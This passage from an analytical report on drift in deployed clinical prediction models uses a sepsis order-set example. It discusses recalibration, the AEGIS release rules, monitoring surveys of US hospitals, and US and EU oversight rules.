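| Patients with a false alert or a missed case | 10.9% | 74.8% | 78.4% | 63.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Mean predicted risk minus observed risk | 0 | 0 | 3.6 points | 0 | 3.6 points |

Changed inputs explain 95% of the damage measured by wrong alerts, but changed risk explains all of the damage to calibration. A hospital that looked only at wrong alerts might conclude that its predicted risks were still accurate.

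Averages can also hide which patients are affected. Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, tests whether either source has made the model worse by more than a set tolerance in any sufficiently large group of patients. It uses part of the data to find a candidate group and the rest to test it. If the test is positive, SHIFT then lists the predictors that could account for the loss. A predictor stays on the list unless the data rule it out, so a small sample can leave a long list.

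The researchers tried SHIFT on a model of unplanned readmission that they had trained at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy at the new hospital was 6.1% lower on average, and 15.4% lower in a group that made up 42% of the patients there. The number of earlier emergency visits was the most likely explanation for both changed inputs and changed risk, which suggested that the hospitals defined it differently. The researchers confirmed that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected this, changed inputs no longer significantly reduced accuracy in any group.

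Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for changed risk alone. They keep the old model's prediction p and use recent outcomes to learn a correction:

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + d₁x₁ + … + dₖxₖ

A penalty pushes most of the d's to zero, and the predictors with nonzero d's are those whose link to the outcome seems to have changed. With enough patients, the order-set example would give a correction of about −1.1 for the lactate order, lowering its weight from 1.4 to 0.3. In real data, the method detected a weaker association between respiratory failure and COVID-19 hospitalization after the Omicron variant arrived. The method works best when only a few links have changed.

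Such a result identifies the lactate order but not the order set. Butler and colleagues point out that the risk for given predictor values can change because the disease process changed, because an unrecorded factor became more common, or because the hospital selected its patients differently. These causes can look the same in the data but need different solutions. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes another case, which fits the order set exactly: when staff change what they record, or when they record it, the records can show both covariate shift and concept shift even though the patients and their risks are the same. To recognise this, someone has to compare the date of the change with the hospital's log of new order sets, tests and software.

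### Responses from least to most invasive

| Response | Cause it suits | What it leaves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the data mapping | A predictor has a new code, unit or measuring device | Any real change in patients or their risk |
| Move the alert threshold | Staff can handle more or fewer alerts than before | The displayed risks and the ranking of patients |
| Adjust the intercept | Every patient's odds have changed by about the same factor | Errors that differ between patients |
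| Adjust the intercept and slope | Predictions are also too extreme or too cautious | The ranking |
| Refit the weights | Some predictors have a new link to the outcome | Lost information and badly recorded outcomes |
| Switch the model off | The alerts do more harm than good | Patients whom the alerts would have helped |

These responses are ranked by how invasive they are, but a hospital doesn't have to try them in that order. Switching the model off is quick and easy to reverse, so it was a sensible first move at Michigan.

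The evidence is clearest for fixing the mapping, because this corrects the fault itself. Grouping the old and new item codes in Boston prevented almost all of the logistic regression's loss of AUROC, and correcting the emergency-visit count removed one source of error in the readmission model.

Moving the threshold has the same effect on alerts as adjusting the intercept. If the true odds are half the predicted odds, a hospital that wants alerts at a true risk of 20% (odds of 1:4) can set the threshold at a predicted risk of 33% (odds of 1:2). Adjusting the intercept or slope does not change how the model ranks patients, as long as the slope stays positive. For staff who see only alerts, recalibration is therefore equivalent to changing the threshold. Recalibration matters more when clinicians read the risk itself or compare it with the risk of a treatment.

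The evidence for adjusting the intercept alone, or the slope as well, varies with the kind of error. Adjusting the intercept was enough for the New York survival model, whose error was mostly a general overestimate of deaths. For a deployed model of malnutrition at a New York health system, adjusting both generally worked better than adjusting the intercept alone, according to *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*. The study did not compare either method with retraining. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* found that calibration remained poor after recalibration and suggested that this was because the populations differed too much. In one case, 3.2% of children with pneumonia had died in the development data, compared with 9.6% in the final test data.

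Refitting a model can correct individual weights but can also worsen predictions that were sound. Singh and colleagues moved a model of public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its AUROC was 0.692. Full retraining raised it to 0.730, and an update limited to the affected group and to demographic predictors raised it to 0.748, but the confidence intervals overlap. Full retraining harmed one subgroup, where the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.66 after the limited update. Those intervals were also very wide, so the results only weakly favour limited updates.

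The case for switching a model off depends on its net benefit. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues discuss a common rule under which miscalibration is harmful if using the model is worse than treating everyone or treating no one. They would also recalibrate a model that passes this test if that could make it meaningfully more useful. Both criteria are better than a significance test, which can flag an error too small to affect any decision.

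### Lowering the intercept in the order-set example

If a model predicts 59 cases at a hospital and 23 occur, the hospital might lower the model's intercept from −4.0 to about −4.98 so that the predicted and actual totals agree.

| | 800 patients with a lactate order | 200 patients without one | Cases predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 2.4% | 1.8% | 23 (observed) |
| Original model | 6.9% | 1.8% | 59 |
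| Lower intercept | 2.7% | 0.7% | 23 |
| Lower weight on the order | 2.4% | 1.8% | 23 |

The average predicted risk is now correct, but the model underestimates the risk by more than half for patients without an order, whose predictions were correct before the repair. A chart of observed and expected cases would not reveal this error, because the ratio would be 1.

Adjusting the slope as well, to 0.22, would give the right risks here, but only because the model has a single predictor. In a model that also used blood pressure, the same adjustment would cut the weight on blood pressure by 78%, even if blood pressure's link to sepsis had not changed.

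With the lower intercept, no patient reaches the 5% predicted risk that triggers the alert, so the hospital has unintentionally switched the alert off. This is better than leaving the original model running. At a threshold of 5%, 19 false alerts count as much as one missed case. Before the order set changed, the original model's net benefit per 1,000 patients was 7 true alerts minus 93/19, or about +2. Afterwards it was 20 minus 780/19, or about −21, compared with zero for no alert.

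Correcting the weight restores calibration, but the model's highest prediction is then 2.4%, too low to trigger the alert. The 100 patients whom doctors would have tested on suspicion still have a risk of 6.9%, but the model can no longer distinguish them from the 700 whom the order set added. The hospital needs another predictor. It now has lactate results for 800 patients instead of 100, so a rebuilt model could use the lactate value instead of whether the test was ordered.

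Hospitals still choose to update the intercept because estimating a new weight takes more patients. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises earlier methodological work that preferred small updates, such as a new intercept, to re-estimating every weight. In this example, a new weight needs seven to eight times as many patients as a new intercept for the same precision. After 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the weight would be about −0.8 to 1.4, so the hospital could barely rule out the old value.

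If the hospital knows the cause, it can avoid this problem by adding lactate orders at random to several years of old records, following the method of Leest and colleagues, and refitting the weight on outcomes it already has. With 30,000 past patients, the margin of error falls from 1.1 to 0.2. This works only if the order set adds lactate orders regardless of patients' risk, as the example assumes.

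### Recalibrating to worse care

Recalibration makes predictions match local outcomes, even when those outcomes are poor. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe* recommends recalibrating cancer models to local results but warns that doing so could embed inequalities in care.

Suppose a national model predicts that 5% of a hospital's heart-surgery patients will die, but poor aftercare raises the actual death rate to 8%. Recalibration raises the prediction to 8% and lowers the observed-to-expected ratio from 1.6 to 1. Patients deciding whether to have surgery there need the 8% figure, but the hospital should keep the old model as a benchmark for judging whether its care is adequate.

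Under-recorded outcomes create a worse problem. If 10% of patients in each of two groups develop sepsis, but staff recognise nine cases in ten in one group and six in ten in the other, the recorded rates are 9% and 6%. Recalibrating each group to its own records would put typical patients in the second group below an alert threshold of 8%, so alerts would stop for the patients whose sepsis staff already miss most often.

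Higher predictions can help a disadvantaged group, though. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a study in which the Framingham model underestimated the risk of heart disease in Indigenous Australians. The researchers recalibrated it without discussing the cause. If poor access to care was part of the cause, the recalibrated model could still help more people get preventive drugs, but relying on it would mean treating Indigenous Australians' higher risk as a fixed fact about them.

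### AEGIS: deciding on a new version

A refitted model needs testing before it replaces the old one. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this, designed for manufacturers that keep retraining their models. After each batch of new data, AEGIS tests the new version on a fixed "golden" set of patients that is never used for training. It then goes down a list of decisions and stops at the first that applies. The paper's thresholds are illustrative.

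| Decision | Rule in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723 |
| Conditional approval | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs badly on the new batch or the drift score exceeds 0.90. Keeping this alarm apart from the decision to accept or reject a new version makes sense, because an old model can be failing while its replacement is sound. The worst case is an alarm and a rejection together, because the old version is at risk and there is no safe new version to replace it.

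Afdideh and colleagues tested the rules on public records of 20,336 intensive-care patients, with 4,067 in the golden set.

| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.72–0.75 | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Another hospital | 0.81 | 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean batch, but training data contaminated with another hospital's | 0.70 | 0 | Clinical review | No |
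| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.70 | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean batch | 0.82 | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.43 | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

The researchers designed versions 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the table shows that the rules run as intended, but not that they detect real problems. Version 8 is still troubling because AEGIS approved it without clinical review, even though its sensitivity was slightly lower than that of version 7 (0.697 against 0.702). Afdideh and colleagues explain that the rules would have sent it to review if the system had not included the alarm. They argue that an alarm about the old model strengthens the case for releasing the new one. It could equally be a reason for more caution, since both versions run on the same strange data.

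A fairer test compared batches of patients from two real hospitals. The drift score separated the hospitals perfectly with 100 patients per batch, but it exceeded the threshold of 0.30 in only 11% of the second hospital's batches of 200, compared with all of its batches of 500. No batch from the original hospital caused a false alarm. A lower threshold would have detected the smaller batches too, at least for this pair of hospitals.

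The second test used brain tumour scans from 2,601 patients, with a real difference between scans taken before surgery and those taken after treatment. The score was the overlap between the model's outline of the tumour core and the correct one. AEGIS rejected two early versions and approved the next five. It rejected the last five because none matched the 0.742 that version 7 had scored on the golden set. Version 8 scored 0.723, and with a tolerance just above 0.019, AEGIS would have approved all five.

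Some of those rejections may have been mistakes. Version 11 scored 0.707 on the golden set but 0.931 on the newest patients, while version 7 had scored 0.892 on an earlier batch. The batches differ, so the later scans may just have been easier. But if a hospital's patients have changed permanently, a fixed golden set favours the model that suits its earlier patients. The alarms were also sensitive to noise. One followed a drop from 0.748 to 0.745 between batches of about 200 patients, which is far smaller than the variation expected by chance.

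AEGIS would probably miss the order-set problem. Its drift score measures only changes in inputs, and seems to be the share of the 34 predictors that have changed significantly (0.41 is 14 out of 34). If only lactate orders changed, even drastically, the score would be 0.03, a tenth of the level that triggers conditional approval. Sensitivity on new patients would seem to improve, and the old weight would still perform well on a golden set from before the change.

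## Who monitors deployed models, and what the rules require

The staff who write a new order set know about the change in advance, but they usually don't know which models use its orders. The people who run the models may know which ones do but not hear about the order set. Monitoring therefore depends on how a hospital divides the work and shares this information.

| | What they can see | Their part in monitoring |
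|---|---|---|
| Frontline staff | Their own patients and changes in routine | Report outputs or alert numbers that seem wrong |
| The hospital's AI committee | Reports from all wards, logs and planned changes | Approve models, investigate problems, and change or stop a model |
| Vendor | The model's design and results from many hospitals | Document the model, correct faults and issue updates |
| Regulator | Makers' applications and reports of serious harm | Set conditions for sale and act on unsafe products |

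*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes a similar division but adds a named clinical owner for each model. Under that proposal, a vendor may supply documents and updates, but the hospital remains responsible for approving and overseeing the model locally. Frontline staff cannot oversee a model alone because, as Sánchez points out, they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge calibration across a population.

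Even where laws apply, people may not know which tasks are theirs. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this problem an "accountability vacuum".

### Four approaches to maintenance

*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) describes four approaches to keeping a model accurate and recommends that hospitals combine them. The table applies each approach to the order-set example. Informaticians are specialists in clinical data systems.

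| Approach | Who leads it | In the order-set example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Data scientists | Build the model without test orders | No design prevents all drift |
| Preemptive | Clinicians, informaticians and IT staff | Before the order set starts, check which models use lactate orders | Nobody foresees every change |
| Responsive | Data scientists | Detect the jump in orders, or 59 predicted cases against 23 observed | Some corrections must wait for new data |
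| Reactive | Clinicians, informaticians and IT staff | Investigate complaints about eight times as many alerts | Patients may come to harm before anyone complains |

According to Davis and colleagues, hospitals have long relied on complaints by default. Davis and colleagues want complaints to be the "mechanism of last resort", because staff who notice a failing model may stop trusting it. They still value reports for revealing problems that accuracy measures miss, such as an alert that reaches staff at the wrong moment, and for catching sudden changes that the other approaches did not detect. Their position may therefore be closer than it seems to that of the 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, which gives clinicians' reports a central role.

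The preemptive approach would take the least work here. The hospital would need a list of the predictors each model uses and a rule that anyone who changes an order set must consult it. Keeping the list current for dozens of models is harder, and Davis and colleagues warn that this kind of oversight takes continuing expert work. Their paper presents no data, so it provides no evidence on whether hospitals that use all four approaches detect drift sooner.

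### From a nurse's report to a decision

Suppose a ward with 30 patients starts using the new order set, the number of patients with a sepsis alert rises from 3 to 24, and a nurse reports the change. *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post Launch Control* recommends that each tool have a named owner who follows up on such reports, and that clinicians know who receives them.

The owner checks the alert log and finds the same rise on other wards. An analyst then finds that the share of patients with a lactate order has risen from 10% to 80%, and matches the date of the change to the introduction of the new order set. The hospital's own record of software versions rules out a vendor update as the cause. Without a record of changes in practice, the analyst might have concluded that patients were sicker.

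The committee switches off the alert, which now does more harm than good, and asks the vendor for a version that uses the lactate value instead of the order. The owner tells the nurse what the committee decided. The vendor should also learn the cause, because other hospitals may soon introduce the same order set.

Michigan's sepsis alert followed part of this route in 2020. The intensive care unit in Bern went further, checking clinicians' complaints about admission alarms against its logs before changing the alerts. It could do this because it was running a trial that logged every prediction. A hospital without such logs would have to start collecting data after the complaint.

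National authorities may not learn of problems with AI devices if clinicians do not know how to report them. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, a commission set up by the United Kingdom's medicines regulator found that many clinicians did not know they could report such problems through the Yellow Card scheme, the national system for reporting harm from medicines and devices.

### How much monitoring US hospitals do

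Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems, up from 66% in 2023. The table covers only those hospitals.

| What the hospital evaluated | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 | Did not know, 2024 |
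|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

Based on the last row, only about 3% of hospitals said they monitored no models after launch. Far more did not know whether they monitored any, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. A clinical department may have been monitoring the models without that person's knowledge, or nobody may have been monitoring them.

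After launch, 58.1% of hospitals monitored all or most of their models, and about another 20% monitored some. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitored models, and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* repeats this as "only 58.1%". Both leave out the hospitals that monitored some of their models, which makes monitoring look less common than it is.

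Even so, the survey probably overstates how many hospitals could detect drift. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and they reported on themselves. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes the question as asking what proportion of models the hospital had evaluated on its own data, including by monitoring after launch. A hospital that calculated the AUROC once a year could therefore count its models as evaluated and still miss a loss of calibration. *From Algorithm to Bedside* claims that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. The survey contradicts this if any evaluation counts, but not if "systematically" means regular checks that could detect the changes described in earlier sections.

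Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 74% said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. A dedicated AI committee was the most common answer (66%) and IT staff the least common (41%). Chang and colleagues compare this shared responsibility to banking, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. Sharing works if each body has its own task, but bodies with the same task may each assume that another is doing it. The low figure for IT staff is also a concern, since they are often the first to know about changes in codes and software.

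Small hospitals lag behind large ones in using these models at all.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 31% | 37% |
| Members of multi-hospital systems | 81% | 86% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% | 59% |
| 400 beds or more | 90% | 96% |

The digital divide between hospitals is wide, but it did not grow between these two years. The gap between system members and independent hospitals went from 50 to 49 percentage points, and the gap between the largest and smallest hospitals stayed at 37. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) nonetheless describes the divide as mounting.

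Independent and rural hospitals that do use predictive AI are also less likely to test it locally. The 2024 survey ended that September, so it predates many current tools. The American Hospital Association (2026) again included questions about AI in its 2026 questionnaire.

### The review of 12 deployments

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarised a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the AI after launch.

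Yesil then writes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which the reported count does not support. A study of how a hospital built and introduced a model may not cover later oversight, or may have ended before oversight began. Monitoring by data scientists would also not count as clinician oversight. The summary does not name the review or explain how its researchers chose the studies. Even if they were chosen at random, 12 studies would be a small sample. If one deployment in five had a formal mechanism, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 7% of the time.

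The finding is therefore compatible with the hospital survey, in which most hospitals reported some monitoring. Clinicians may have no formal role in much of that monitoring, which would be a weakness if they are often the first to know about a change in practice.

Published guidance gives hospitals little practical help. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health care, 16 of which included maintenance and monitoring. Seventeen of the 19 scored 3 or less on a scale from 1 to 7 for how well they addressed implementation, including feasibility and resources. Hospitals also have few examples to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that the strongest evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies, mainly in high-income countries and in technically mature services such as radiology.

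### US rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but many prediction models fall outside its control. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets several conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images and that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022, FDA guidance classified software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026. The original Epic sepsis model had no FDA clearance and was subject only to hospital oversight, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026).

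When a model counts as a medical device, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. This system is poorly suited to detecting drift, because a patient whose alert failed to fire looks like any other patient with a late diagnosis, and staff may have no reason to suspect the model.

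The FDA can require follow-up studies of particular devices, but it has no general rule that makers must measure accuracy at every hospital. Two FDA documents address monitoring but impose no duties. The first, in September 2025, asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. The second, a 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, also covers monitoring after sale and was open for comment until 19 October, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

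The FDA lets makers get some updates authorised in advance. Under guidance from December 2024, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a lower intercept when a hospital's observed-to-expected ratio drops below 0.8, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 65%. Release rules like those of AEGIS could form part of such a plan. The plan makes repairs faster but doesn't ensure that they are correct. In the order-set example, this rule would lower the intercept even though the fault lies in one weight.

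FDA clearance also gives a hospital little evidence that a device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device cleared by December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

A US health department rule requires companies that make certified health record systems to give users information for evaluating the companies' predictive tools, including how the companies monitor each tool's validity over time. The rule does not require hospitals to read the information or act on it. These duties began in January 2025, but the department proposed removing them in December 2025, so hospitals should check whether that change is final before relying on the information.

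The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends formal AI governance, ongoing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. It was voluntary when it appeared, so it did not make monitoring a condition of accreditation.

States have begun to pass their own laws. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that California enacted a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI. Such a law could help monitoring by protecting clinicians who disagree with a model, but hospitals would still have to record and count the disagreements.

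### EU rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale. The EU AI Act adds duties for hospitals that use high-risk AI. According to Cognizant, these hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also inform the maker and the authorities immediately of any serious incident.

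Six months is too short a time to keep logs for some models. Clalit's model predicts hospital stays over the next year, so a hospital that deleted such a model's logs after six months could not compare the model's predictions with complete outcomes.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Medical devices belong to the second group if they need assessment by an outside body, as most software that guides diagnosis or treatment does. The August 2028 date therefore applies to most clinical prediction models. The earlier date may apply to systems for emergency patient triage, because they are on the Act's own list.

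A hospital that refits a vendor's model without the vendor could become responsible for documenting and testing it as a maker would. Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's duties, unless the maker planned the change and included it in the original assessment. Choosing an alert threshold within the range in the maker's instructions should not transfer those duties.

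### Who should do and pay for local checks

The American Medical Association wants physicians, developers and healthcare organisations to have distinct duties, according to a new brief that Vaidya (2026) reports on in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Deciding who pays is harder, since *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes monitoring and recalibration as rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory.

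There is a good case for making vendors pay for monitoring, since they profit from the models, know how they work, and can run one check for many customers. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the maker of their record system. *'AI is a living organism'* (Dyrda, 2026) covers two chief medical information officers' views on vendors' accountability after launch.

However, a vendor has an interest in good results and may not know about local changes. Epic reported a much higher AUROC for its first sepsis model than independent researchers found at Michigan. Epic replied that hospitals must fine-tune the model before using it, which leaves much of the local work to them. In 2024 the company released free software for checking models on local data, but someone still has to run it and interpret the results.

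Staff time is a particular problem for small hospitals. If checking one model takes an analyst 40 hours, a hospital that checks ten models every three months needs 1,600 analyst hours a year, close to a full-time job. If 20 hospitals in one system used the same models and an analyst could check them for all 20 in the same time, each hospital's share would be 80 hours. This may help explain a pattern reported by the Association of Health Care Journalists. Its article *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local evaluation was more common in multi-hospital systems and in hospitals with high operating margins. It also includes the researchers' suggestion that other hospitals might forgo thorough evaluation because of cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, or a belief that it wasn't required.

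Even with enough money to hire more analysts, a small hospital would have too few outcomes to detect modest drift quickly. A vendor or regional health system could do the statistical work and compare results across similar hospitals. The small hospital would still need to keep a dated log of changes in practice, track the number of alerts, and have someone receive and follow up on staff reports. These tasks need little statistical skill, and a distant vendor cannot do them well.

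This arrangement would work only if the vendor shared unfavourable results. Hospitals could require this in their contracts, along with the right to have someone else repeat the checks. A small hospital has little bargaining power with a large vendor, so it may need to negotiate jointly with other hospitals or rely on regulators to require such terms.
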